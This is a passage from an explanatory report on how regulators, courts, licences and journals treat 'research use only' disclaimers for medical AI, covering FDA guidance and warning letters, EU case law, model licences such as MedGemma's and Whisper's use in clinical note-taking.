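The FDA weighs these factors together, and no single one decides the outcome. It also considers how the product was sold in the past. If a company used to sell a component for clinical tests and now sells it to the same laboratories in the same way under an RUO label, its intent has probably not changed.

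It is hard to define what counts as clinical interpretation by an AI. A classifier returns a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as a positive result. Publishing the threshold is ordinary good practice, because researchers need it to reproduce a paper's figures. But the threshold becomes a clinical instruction once developers recommend it for emergency departments in the documentation.

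Under the guidance, promotional material also counts against a maker if it suggests that clinical laboratories can validate a product themselves and then offer it as their own test. Developers of medical AI often give similar advice, such as "validate locally before clinical use". They mean it as a caution, and it is good advice for a hospital, but it assumes that clinical use will follow, so a regulator could read it as encouraging that use.

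Help with clinical validation is even stronger evidence, because a laboratory that validates a test for patients is not doing so for research. This seems harsh on an academic group that only wants to stop a hospital from using its model badly, but the group can legitimately give the same help in a clinical study that follows the rules for investigational devices.

Some makers ask customers to certify that they will not use a product clinically. The FDA treats such a programme as one factor among others and says that it does not relieve the maker of responsibility for its own labelling and distribution. *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only* (Mullen and Gibbs, 2013) reports that the FDA proposed certification in a draft policy in the early 1990s. Many companies adopted it, but the agency never finalised the policy. It left certification out of its 2011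 draft guidance, then brought it back in 2013 but gave it little weight.

The AI equivalent is a box that users tick before downloading model weights. It notifies users of the restrictions and gives the developer a record of their agreement. But anyone can tick a box, and a developer who can see that an account belongs to a chain of imaging clinics with no research department has better evidence of how the model will be used.

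### The abandoned rule on supplying clinical users

The FDA once proposed to go much further. Its 2011 draft for public comment, *Commercially Distributed In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only*, said the agency would count sales to a clinical laboratory, and any support for the laboratory, against a manufacturer that "knows, or has reason to know" that the laboratory uses the product for diagnosis. A manufacturer that learned of such use was to stop those sales or comply fully with the device rules. The proposal covered even manufacturers that had never made a diagnostic claim.

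The FDA argued that research-use-only (RUO) products could pose a serious risk when laboratories used them to manage patients, because nobody had established how well they performed and their makers might not follow good manufacturing practice. Manufacturers objected that they would be held responsible for their customers' decisions. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that a member of Congress introduced a bill in August 2013 to limit the FDA's power to block sales of these products.

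That November, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, told a House subcommittee that he knew of companies promoting RUO products for diagnosis but had no evidence that patients had been harmed. Mullen and Gibbs report that he also said the agency had understood that it had to drop the "reason to know" standard. The final guidance, published later that month, omitted it. The two lawyers are not neutral, since their firm had formally asked the FDA to drop the rule, but their account of the change matches the two texts of the guidance.

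The lack of evidence of harm was weak reassurance. The FDA itself said that patients do not know their results came from a research product, so a wrong diagnosis would probably be hard to trace back to one. The legal objection was stronger, because a duty to cut off customers whenever there is "reason to know" would have required suppliers to investigate what every laboratory did with a general research tool.

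The FDA dropped the duty to stop selling, but Section 801.4 still allows a maker's knowledge of actual use as evidence of intent. The 2013 guidance also still treats routine sales calls to laboratories that do no research as evidence of intent, and a company that makes such calls will almost certainly learn who its customers are.

### Three ways to release the chest X-ray classifier

Suppose the university laboratory could release its classifier in any of three ways. The model and its accuracy are the same each time.

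| | Weights for researchers | Public demo page | Hospital pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer offers | A paper, code and weights in a repository | A page where anyone can upload an X-ray | Installation in radiology departments by a spin-off company |
| Disclaimer | "Research prototype, not authorised for patient care" | "Not for clinical use" beside the upload button | "For research use only" in the contract, plus a signed certificate |
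| What the user sees | A file of probabilities for a batch of images | Named findings for one image, with coloured bars | Findings beside the patient's name in the reading software |
| Who gets it | Mostly people who can run the code | Anyone, including patients | Hospitals with no research project |
| Does the conduct fit the disclaimer? | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The first release is the easiest to defend because the paper reports performance on a named dataset, the instructions explain how to run the code, and the people likely to download the weights are mostly researchers. The laboratory could still undermine that defense by announcing in a press release that the tool is ready to help emergency departments.

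The demo page is harder to judge. Its developers may intend it only as an illustration for readers of the paper, but it handles one patient's image at a time, names diseases, and is open to people whose only use for it is to find out what is wrong with them. Under the US rule, both its design and its distribution count against the four-word warning. The laboratory could replace the upload button with a fixed set of archived X-rays, so that readers could still see how the classifier behaves but nobody could use it on themselves.

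In the hospital pilot, almost everything the company does contradicts the label. It calls on radiology departments, shows results to doctors who are treating patients, and helps each hospital choose a threshold for its own cases. The certificates do little to support the label, because the company itself installed the software in the reading room. The company should either run the pilot as a clinical investigation or obtain marketing authorisation.

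### DRG Instruments and SeniorLife.AI

The FDA rarely takes action over research labels. Its letter to Agena Bioscience was the first to the maker of a research-use-only (RUO) product in more than five years, according to Mondaq's *What to Watch Potential Increase in Enforcement of RUO Diagnostics*. RAPS's *FDA reprimands test makers over improper severity* reports that the agency cited Agena's distribution records and customer list to argue that the company was marketing a research-labelled colon panel for diagnosis. The next letter, to DRG Instruments, surprised lawyers who had expected little enforcement under a new administration.

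DRG makes laboratory kits in Marburg, Germany, including one that measures the hormone cortisol in saliva and has an RUO label. An FDA investigator visited in November 2024, and the agency set out its findings the following March in a warning letter, FDA's *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025). Nearly every kind of conduct in the 2013 guidance appears in it:

- DRG's website described the RUO kit as suitable for "quantitative in vitro diagnostic measurement", referred to "the patient sample", and listed diagnosis among its applications.
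- The instructions told people not to eat, drink or brush their teeth for 30 minutes before giving a sample, which makes sense for testing patients but not for a test still in laboratory development.
- Sales records showed shipments to several companies that perform clinical analysis, with no sign that they also did research.
- DRG advertised "industry leading accuracy" in a comparison with a reference test.

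A customer's written assurance carries little weight if public information contradicts it. The company showed the investigator letters in which some customers certified that they knew the kit was only for research, but it had no letter from one customer. The FDA then looked at the customers' websites, which strongly suggested that they were testing patients.

DRG also sold a version of the same test for diagnosis. The FDA had cleared an earlier design in 2005, but DRG later changed the antibody and the measuring range without a new clearance. The agency had already warned DRG about the antibody in 2017. The research-use-only kit had the same antibody type and range as the altered diagnostic kit. This background made the research label harder to believe, a problem that a developer with no clinical product would not have. The FDA said it would take steps to stop both kits at the US border until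 DRG dealt with the violations.

SeniorLife.AI's technology is closer to that of the X-ray classifier. The app, from a company in Bellevue, Washington, analyses video of older people walking and tracks their gaze on a tablet. The company had registered it with the FDA as measuring exercise equipment, a category for devices that help people rebuild muscle or recover movement in their joints. In its August 2025 letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), the FDA compared this category with the company's website, which advertised a five-minute test for early signs of Alzheimer's disease, AI models that "recommend therapies", and a "quick pre-diagnosis".

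The FDA concluded that screening for Alzheimer's is a different use from measuring exercise, so the app needed its own premarket submission. The company had not relied on a research disclaimer, and its app-store listings even said "FDA Approved" when the agency had given no approval. But its case fails for the same reason as the developer's three-step argument. A company cannot choose its legal status by calling its product "exercise equipment" or a "research prototype" if its other statements describe a diagnostic product. Using the term "pre-diagnosis" instead of "diagnosis" also made no difference.

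Both letters make allegations that no court has tested. The FDA relied heavily on what the companies themselves had written, so the letters are better evidence of how it treats careless marketing than of how it would treat a developer who says nothing wrong and later learns that doctors are using its model.

### WHOOP and the change of policy in 2026

WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep and exercise, and its Blood Pressure Insights feature gives members a daily estimate of their blood pressure. Although this is a finished consumer product rather than a research prototype, the case is relevant because the FDA explained directly why it gave the company's disclaimers so little weight.

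WHOOP met the agency twice in May 2025 and put its case in writing on 2 June. It argued that the feature was not a device because the company did not intend it to diagnose or treat disease. It also relied on a statutory exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. When the talks ended, the company said it would keep selling the feature.

The FDA rejected these arguments on 14 July in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It reasoned that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that provides one is intended for diagnosis even if its maker never mentions a disease. The agency noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosing these conditions either. It also pointed to the feature's gauge, which used green, yellow and orange to show a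 target range, and to marketing that promised "medical-grade health & performance insights".

The disclaimers could not outweigh what the product did by design. The FDA added that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which in its view showed that the disclaimers did not work. This last point is weaker, because the letter does not give the number of people who did so, and hardly any warning would count as effective if a few users ignoring it were enough to discredit it. The argument from design would apply even more strongly to a demo page that reports a probability of pneumonia, which is closer to a diagnosis than a blood pressure reading is.

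The agency also explained that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure, which often has no symptoms, and delay treatment that might prevent a stroke or heart attack.

Less than six months later, the FDA changed its policy. In FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, the agency says that products which estimate blood pressure with non-invasive sensors may count as general wellness products if the estimates are solely for wellness. They must meet several conditions:

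- The product is not implanted and does not use technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
- The maker does not intend it for diagnosing or treating disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device.
- Nothing in its claims, functions or outputs guides specific clinical action.
- It does not display values that mimic clinical ones unless someone has validated them, for example through the manufacturer's own testing.

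One of the guidance's examples is a wrist-worn product that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery, a description that closely fits WHOOP. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls the change a "notable course correction".

The FDA then sent WHOOP an end-of-enforcement notice in 2026. A company spokesperson told Fierce Biotech, a trade news site, that the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature. WHOOP had made "targeted modifications" to the feature and its labelling to reinforce its wellness purpose, and described the changes as "purely visual".

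This change came from the FDA's new view of blood pressure readings, not from the disclaimer. The new guidance does give disclaimers some role. Another of its examples is a sensor for elite athletes that the maker labels as for fitness only and not for diagnosis. But the sensor's values also need validation, and the advertising, interface and functions must all fit the stated purpose. Under the new criteria, calling a product "medical grade" is enough to disqualify it, so WHOOP's old slogan would now count against it.

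The FDA's decision not to enforce is also not a ruling that the feature was never a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes software for general health that is unrelated to disease, which the statute excludes, from other low-risk wellness products, for which the FDA merely chooses not to enforce the rules. The agency can revise that choice, as WHOOP's experience that year showed. Being covered by the policy also doesn't mean that the FDA has found a product safe or effective.

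The X-ray laboratory cannot use the wellness policy, because the policy excludes products that refer to specific diseases in order to detect them, and that is nearly all a chest X-ray classifier does. Other routes to patients avoid device review, such as the exemption for some clinical decision support, but they do not depend on a disclaimer either.

### Stated purpose and function in the EU

EU law gives more weight to a manufacturer's own statement of purpose. The leading case is Brain Products v BioSemi (C-219/11), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2012. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system called ActiveTwo that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that researchers used it to study cognition and that BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. The court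 held that the device rules do not cover a product that its manufacturer does not intend for a medical purpose, even if the product otherwise fits the definition of a medical device.

This is deliberately much more favorable to research prototypes than the American approach. The Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, had warned that a wider reading would make it impossible to market products designed for research. But he also said, as William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* describes, that a product that by its nature has only medical uses is a medical device, whatever its manufacturer calls it.

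That limit could matter a great deal for the X-ray classifier, because a program that finds pneumonia seems to have only a medical use, whereas a recorder of brain signals has obvious uses in psychology. The laboratory's best answer is that researchers also study classifiers themselves, to find out how they fail or whether they are biased. That answer is convincing if the laboratory releases only the model's weights, but much less so if it runs a web page that invites people to upload their own X-rays.

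In Snitem (C-329/16), decided in 2017, the court applied the same approach to software. The program in that case helped doctors prescribe by detecting contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) reports that the court set two conditions that software must meet to be a medical device. First, its objective, as defined by the manufacturer, must be specifically medical, so use in a medical setting is not enough. The second condition concerns what the software actually does. Minssen, Mimler and Mak note in their commentary on the judgment that the software need not act directly in or on the human body.

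The court restated the two-part test on 2 July 2026 in Diagramm Halbach (C-427/24), a dispute over blank hospital wristbands. The maker's promotional material talked about medication errors and patient safety, but the bands only identified people, and the court held that they were not medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that only statements about how people are to use the product count towards its intended purpose, and that the product must also be objectively capable of a medical function. In Snitem, the court had found such a function in software that processed a patient's data to produce information that could help a doctor, rather than merely storing or transmitting it. Sidley, another law firm, expects the judgment to help with borderline AI tools.

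The X-ray classifier clearly meets the function test because it processes a patient's image and produces information that could help a doctor. Its status in the EU therefore depends almost entirely on its stated purpose and differs across the three releases. The weights for researchers resemble ActiveTwo. The hospital pilot has a medical purpose in its sales material, which counts under the EU definition just as the label does. The demo page again falls between these two cases. The court reads a maker's statements from the recipient's point of view, and a patient who sees "pneumonia" in large type may not take "not for clinical use" as describing the page's purpose.

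The important difference from US law is that the EU definition depends only on the maker's own materials and does not mention the maker's knowledge that customers are using a product on patients. A European laboratory that receives an email from a clinic describing such use is therefore at less legal risk than an American one, provided that it does not reply with advice on thresholds. Even so, Osborne Clarke warn that removing medical language from a product that meets the definition will not take it outside the regulation.

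### Language models that drift beyond their purpose

All these tests assume that the maker knows what its product does. A chest X-ray classifier with 14 outputs can report only those 14 findings, but a large language model can answer almost any question, so a maker who sincerely intends to build an administrative tool may still produce one that gives diagnoses.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, examined this problem in its AI Airlock programme, which explores regulatory questions using real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports on a February 2026 meeting of people from industry, the health service, universities and regulators. It records the participants' opinions, not MHRA policy. The workshop included no experiments, so the report does not show how often models exceed their purpose.

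The discussion centred on two products. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes clinical notes, and its maker has declared it a device in the lowest risk class. The participants tried to identify when such a tool stops documenting a consultation and starts supporting a diagnosis. They also worried that doctors who find the notes reliable may stop checking them, which would weaken that safeguard. The other product was Nu, a health coach that the digital clinic Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have it explain customers' blood test results. The participants thought that using a person's own medical data like this could turn the coach into a medical device.

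The participants felt that if a model tells someone "You have this disease", the maker's stated intent and a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" are insufficient. They thought the product's regulatory status should depend on what it actually does and the risks it poses. This view is closer to the FDA's argument from design in the WHOOP letter than to the Court of Justice's respect for stated purpose in Brain Products.

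They were more relaxed about a model whose output reads "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user. That distinction seems weak. An 87% probability of pneumonia from a classifier also means only that the patient may have it, and few patients would find that reassuring. In the same report, the MHRA explains that for products aimed at the public, an indicative diagnosis can count as direct diagnosis under the rules on risk classes.

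The participants wanted makers to watch for drift after release, using internal performance data and outside signals such as customer reviews. Ordinary users may not notice that a tool has gone beyond what its maker validated, so they suggested that clinicians and the health system could serve as "smoke detectors". The participants also recommended technical guardrails, such as limiting a model to a fixed set of uses or disabling diagnostic answers in a tool not meant to give them.

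The workshop participants acknowledged that a health coach whose guardrails stop it from discussing symptoms may lose its users to a general-purpose chatbot without such limits. They argued that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice altogether, which would require the cooperation of companies that do not make medical devices and were not the subject of the workshop.

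## How developers restrict the use of research models

Developers who want more than a disclaimer can restrict a model's use in several ways. From weakest to strongest, these are a sentence in the model's documentation, a licence term, an agreement that people must accept before downloading, keeping the weights private, and allowing use only inside a study. Stronger restrictions give developers more control over who uses the model but usually make it harder for outsiders to test.

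### From a line in a README to a study protocol

TotalSegmentator, a program from University Hospital Basel that outlines organs and bones in CT and MR scans, has this sentence in its README, the page of instructions that comes with the software: "This is not a medical device and is not intended for clinical usage." The sentence follows a tip on running the program without a graphics card. Users may never open the README, because one command installs the software and the model weights normally download automatically when it runs. Even if users read the sentence, nobody can enforce it against them.

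Many models have no such sentence. Liang and colleagues, cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), found that fewer than half of the models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, and that developers rarely filled in the limitations section. Among the site's 500 most-downloaded models, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498, though many had only vague warnings such as "may generate harmful content" (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), roughly 60% of 100 cards listed uses the model was not intended for.

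Those surveys cover models of every kind. *OpenRad* (Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues, 2026) indexed 1,694 radiology models with public code or weights. Only 27 had a model card in ATLAS, the Radiological Society of North America's collection.

Some researchers have designed better model cards for medicine. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a "clinical boundary" section, in which the developer names the intended user, the decision the model may inform and the human check it needs. *AID-RT*, a card for radiotherapy models, has fields for intended users and regulatory clearance. A clinician would learn far more from either than from a bare disclaimer, but a developer who fills one in comes close to stating an intended purpose.

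A licence term has more legal force than a disclaimer because copyright law normally forbids copying without permission, and the owner can set conditions on that permission. But it is up to the owner to enforce the term, and the owner may never learn of a breach if the model runs on a clinic's own computers. A patient harmed by a clinic that ignored the term generally has no claim under it.

An owner who finds a violation may still have a weak case. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires a human author, so it may not cover model weights, which an automated training process produces. Some developers publish a separate acceptable use policy, but to enforce it they need to show that the user agreed to it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Only 106 of the 500 models had such a policy.

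Developers also undermine their own restrictions by choosing a standard open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These licences allow use for any purpose, so a separate ban on clinical use conflicts with the licence, which will often override it. Both licences are common in medical AI. Among the medical language models in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Lingshu has an MIT licence and BioMistral has Apache 2.0, so any caution in their documentation is probably only advice.

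Gated access requires people to accept terms before they can download anything, so developers can prove that users agreed. How much it restricts access depends on whether anyone reads the applications. On the page for Google's *medgemma 4b it*, a version of its open medical model MedGemma, a visitor logs in, clicks to accept the terms and gets the files at once. The page recorded 284,977 downloads in a month, too many for anyone to vet by hand.

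PhysioNet, a repository of clinical data, has stricter access rules for MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray dataset. Applicants must establish their identity, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. University Hospital Basel builds a restriction into its TotalSegmentator software, where a few functions work only after the user obtains and enters a licence number. None of these restrictions physically stops an approved user from passing the files to someone else.

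A developer that keeps a model's weights private can enforce the restriction without going to court. It can publish only the paper, or run the model on its own server, where it can monitor use, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. But if anyone can query the hosted model, keeping the weights private only protects it from being copied. A worried patient could use the X-ray laboratory's demo page just as easily if the university had never released the weights.

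Withholding a model also prevents readers from checking the paper about it. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a review of 68 studies, found public code for only 15% of them and cites radiology research in which 11% of deep-learning models had code. Caution about patients probably doesn't explain all of the missing code.

The strongest restriction is to use the model only inside a study, as Google has done with AMIE, its research system for diagnostic conversations. The protocol specifies who may use the model, on which patients, and what they may do with its output. The sponsor, the ethics committee, or a regulator with jurisdiction can stop the study. This control fails if staff depart from the protocol or the hospital leaves the tool running when the study ends. If the team has also posted the weights online, the protocol does not bind the people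 who download them.

### What the terms of current releases allow

In MedGemma's model card, Google says that the model's outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment decisions, and that developers should validate and adapt the model first. Elsewhere, Google describes the model as not "yet clinical-grade". Readers could easily take these statements for a ban on clinical use.

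Google's binding terms, the *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), do not ban clinical use. They define "Clinical Use" as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, but otherwise use the phrase only in the definition of a regulatory authorisation. Anyone who copies or distributes the model must "when applicable, seek" that authorisation. The terms do not explicitly require them to obtain it, although a company that sold a product after a regulator refused it would presumably breach the separate term against breaking the law.

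Google's terms for MedGemma protect its own regulatory position more directly than they protect patients. Users may not do anything that could cause a health regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device, and Google may end the agreement if it reasonably concludes that a regulator might do so. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans unlicensed medical practice and automated healthcare decisions that affect people's rights or well-being. A company can therefore build a diagnostic product on MedGemma as long as Google is not the product's legal manufacturer. If someone sues over the company's use of the model, the company must cover Google's costs.

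The sample code in the model card prompts the model with "You are an expert radiologist" and a request to describe a chest X-ray, which gives a different impression from the warnings below it. The code is only a demonstration, but it is the first thing many developers will copy.

Microsoft is stricter with LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about biomedical images. In the model card, Microsoft rules out clinical care and puts "any deployed use case", commercial or otherwise, out of scope. It licenses the data, code and weights for research only, according to a 2024 copy of the code page.

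Microsoft words the restrictions on its other medical models differently. It describes MedImageInsight, an imaging model, as not intended for clinical settings "as-is", which leaves room for someone to adapt it. An earlier page for a chest X-ray model that drafts findings is harder to follow, because Microsoft licensed the model for research only and told people not to use it in direct clinical care, but also made users solely responsible for putting it into "any product used for clinical purposes".

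TotalSegmentator has a clinical disclaimer, but the licence for most of its functions has no matching restriction. In the forum post *TotalSegmentator v2*, a team member explains that the main functions are free for any use, including commercial use. People with clinical or commercial plans for the few restricted functions should contact the developer. According to RSNA, the CT version has more than 300,000 users and processes over 100,000 images a day. Probably not all of those images belong to research projects.

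Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) include restrictions on use. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, helped to create OpenRAIL-M, a version that developers can attach to any model. It prohibits, among other things, using the model to "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". This wording fits tools for doctors as well as chatbots that advise the public, though the drafters may have been thinking of the chatbots. The clause has no exception for products that have been validated or authorised so, read literally, it would stop a hospital from using a certified device built on the model.

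Dataset agreements can restrict models too. The terms for LLaVA-Med's training data expressly prohibit clinical use of any model trained on the data, so they are meant to cover even a company that never uses Microsoft's weights. It is doubtful whether such a term could bind a hospital that buys the finished product and has never seen the data or the licence. People who sign the more modest MIMIC-CXR agreement promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research, not to share their access and not to try to identify patients.

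| Release | Limit on clinical use | Could someone build a clinical product on it? | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | Outputs not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment | Yes, after validation and any authorisation the law requires | Model card, with separate terms that users must accept |
| LLaVA-Med | No clinical care and no deployment of any kind | No | Model card and research-only licence |
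| MedImageInsight | Not for clinical settings "as-is" | Apparently, after adaptation | Model page |
| TotalSegmentator, main functions | Not intended for clinical usage | The licence allows it, subject to device law | README |
| Any model under OpenRAIL-M | No medical advice or interpretation of results | No, even with authorisation | Licence |
| LLaVA-Med training data | No clinical use of models trained on the data | No | Data terms |

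### After fine-tuning, merging and reposting

A laboratory may forbid clinical use in the licence for its X-ray model, but a second group can fine-tune the weights on its own hospital's images and post the result. The laboratory then relies on the second group to pass the restriction on to users of the new model.

Google has tried to make this compulsory. Its terms cover modified copies of MedGemma, works based on it, and models trained to imitate it, including those trained on synthetic data it generates. Anyone who redistributes any of these must include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement and supply a copy of the terms. When distributing files, they must also add a short notice. Hugging Face's *Gemma3 / Notice* is an example. It has two sentences, each linking to a set of Google's terms, and doesn't mention patients.

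Two other accounts have reposted a later version of the model on the Hugging Face pages *medgemma 1.5 4b it* and *MedGemma 1.5 model card*. Both copies kept Google's card and the line about the licence, but the owner of each copy decides whether visitors must accept anything before downloading. Google's record of users covers only its own page.

OpenRAIL-M has a similar aim. Its preamble, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, covers the model "and its derivatives". But Mitchell (2023) argues in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that a stronger licence could clearly require developers to bind their own users to the restrictions and to enforce them.

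Merging and distillation make it harder still to tell which terms apply to a model. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, and the result may be subject to the terms of both. The same can happen with distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* lists versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that have an MIT licence but also inherit terms from Meta's Llama, so someone who reads only the MIT licence will miss Llama's restrictions.

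*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often licence labels survive when datasets and models are reused. The audit traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. It grouped licences into categories, including one for AI-specific licences such as OpenRAIL and Llama's. That category was kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and most of the applications had a permissive licence instead. Of the 321 applications with a known licence downstream of StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, 314 had a licence from a different category than StarCoder's.

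An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 0.4% of AI-specific licences survived. The two audits used different samples, so the gap between their figures is not evidence of improvement. Restrictions also disappear before a model reaches an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found that licences tend to become less restrictive as one developer fine-tunes another's work.

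These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. The audits compare licence categories, but an application's own code can lawfully have a different licence from the model it uses, as long as the model's terms still accompany it. The 2026 sample also consists of popular models with declared training data, which developers provide for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. Neither audit examined medical models separately. Still, a programmer who sees only "MIT" on an application has no reason to suspect that it contains a model whose terms ban medical use. Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well as a licence.

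Research software can also move closer to patient care while the written restriction on its use stays in place. OsiriX's *TotalSegmentator* page offers the program as a plugin and bars its use in patient care. But the plugin requires OsiriX MD, the version of the viewer with FDA clearance, and the company advertises it as "revolutionizing the workflow for radiologists". In June 2026, the company deepc added TotalSegmentator to its clinical AI platform for research use, according to a release posted by the investor Sofinnova Partners (2026). A radiologist who has research and authorised tools in one system must remember which results may influence a report.

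### Whisper and medical notes

OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in 2022 under the MIT licence. In the model card, the company recommended against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" such as decision-making, where errors could have serious consequences, but the licence did not prohibit such use.

The company Nabla built a medical note-taking tool on Whisper. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits.

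Whisper's transcripts sometimes include things nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested it on about 13,000 short audio clips and found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented text added violence or false associations. People interviewed by the Associated Press described much higher rates. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and one developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000.

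These numbers differ partly because a longer recording has more chances to contain invented text. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of an invention, a consultation as long as 90 clips would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. But none of these figures is an error rate for Nabla's product. Many of the speakers in *Careless Whisper* had aphasia, a language disorder, and Nabla had fine-tuned its version on medical language.

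Nabla told the Associated Press that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It also said that its tool required clinicians to edit and approve each note. This review is a safeguard, but Nabla deleted the original audio for what it called "data safety reasons". A doctor checking a note at the end of a busy clinic therefore had to rely on memory, and nobody could later compare a doubtful note with the recording.

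Nabla could do this without breaking any terms. It could also argue that writing notes is not decision-making because the doctor still decides, although the next doctor to see the patient may well base a decision on the note. OpenAI's caution was too vague to settle whether writing notes counted as decision-making, and the MIT licence gave OpenAI no way to enforce the caution.

### The dispute over open release

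Open weights make independent testing easier. *OpenMedEval* reports tests of 172 open models on 326,000 medical questions, which would be much harder if each developer had to approve access. Open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patient data elsewhere. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a team working with Lausanne University Hospital studied only open models because regulations ruled out external services for patient data.

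Open models may matter even more where specialists and internet connections are scarce. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* lists cervical cancer screening in Zambia, eye care in India, and an offline version of MedGemma for health workers in rural Uganda. The page showcases these projects but is not evidence that patients did better. Terms like those for LLaVA-Med would prohibit all three projects, even if the teams had validated their tools carefully.

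The main objection is that nobody can recall open weights. Google released MedGemma on 20 May 2025, and on 9 July it fixed a fault that had slightly degraded the model's performance on tasks combining text and images. Anyone who had downloaded the weights during those seven weeks kept the faulty version until they replaced it, whereas Google could have corrected a hosted model for every user at once. Google's terms reserve a right to restrict use remotely and require users to delete their copies if the agreement ends, but Google has no remote access to a copy on an offline laptop. But the model is useful in rural Uganda because it works offline.

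Advocates of openness can also exaggerate how much outsiders can inspect. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) points out that most "open" medical language models come without details of their training data or how developers prepared it. A hospital can test such a model on its own cases, but it cannot find out whether the training data included patients like its own or questions from a public test.

Open release seems defensible for a chest X-ray classifier, because the likely harm is that someone trusts a wrong answer, and independent testing is one of the best ways to find where the model is wrong. The laboratory should still require people to request access to the weights, even if it approves every request. It would then have an email address for each recipient and could warn them when someone finds a fault, though the requirement would not keep out a determined clinic.

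## What journals, preprint servers and reporting guidelines require

Many people who hear about a research prototype read only the paper or its abstract, and never see the prototype's licence or download page. Journals and preprint servers set conditions for publishing the paper. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper on a given type of study should disclose, and they bind authors only if a journal enforces them. None of the main guidelines for medical AI requires the words "not for clinical use", although several cover the facts a reader would need to reach that conclusion.

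### Cautions on preprint servers

A preprint is a paper posted before peer review. medRxiv, the main preprint server for the health sciences, warns that preprints "should not be relied on to guide clinical practice" or health-related behaviour, and asks news media not to report them as established information. The publisher BMJ, which helped to found medRxiv, gives nearly the same warning in its *Preprints* policy and extends it to health policy. *Preprints in the Public Eye* (2021), a set of recommendations from ASAPbio, a group that promotes preprints, advised servers to put a prominent disclaimer of this kind on clinical research.

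The caution is about peer review, so it is the same for a university prototype and a device that hospitals already use legally. Suppose the X-ray laboratory posts its paper on medRxiv and a journal later publishes it. Readers of the journal version do not see the server's caution, even though the classifier is no closer to authorisation. A laboratory that wants a lasting warning has to include it in the paper itself.

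medRxiv does impose some conditions on authors. They must declare that they have the necessary ethics approvals and consent, disclose funding and competing interests, and give the registration number of any clinical trial. The server screens submissions for material that might pose a health risk and can decline any paper, but its submission rules do not cover the regulatory status of a device. Authors can later mark a preprint as withdrawn, but the original normally stays accessible, along with anything it claimed about readiness for patients.

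### Journal rules on registration and readiness

The firmest journal rule affecting medical AI concerns trial registration. *Clinical Trials*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), recommends that editors consider a trial for publication only if the investigators registered it publicly by the time the first patient consented. It defines a trial as research that prospectively assigns people to a health-related intervention to study its relationship with a health outcome. This definition counts devices as interventions and does not require a control group.

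Under that definition, the X-ray laboratory does not need to register a test on archived images. A silent trial also seems to fall outside the rule, because patients get the same care they would have had anyway. A study counts as a trial if a hospital lets the classifier sort the queue and records how patients fare. It is less clear whether a study of radiologists' accuracy with the classifier counts, since a doctor's accuracy is not obviously a health outcome. The laboratory would be wise to register it anyway. ICMJE encourages registration even where it does not require it, and considers registration at the time of submission too late to serve its purpose.

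ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, lets investigators keep the details of a trial of an unauthorised device in a "lock box", out of public view, until the device is approved. ICMJE's registration policy treats such a registration as inadequate, so investigators who want to publish in its journals must opt for public posting from the start. However, the policy doesn't require the eventual paper to say that the device is unauthorised.

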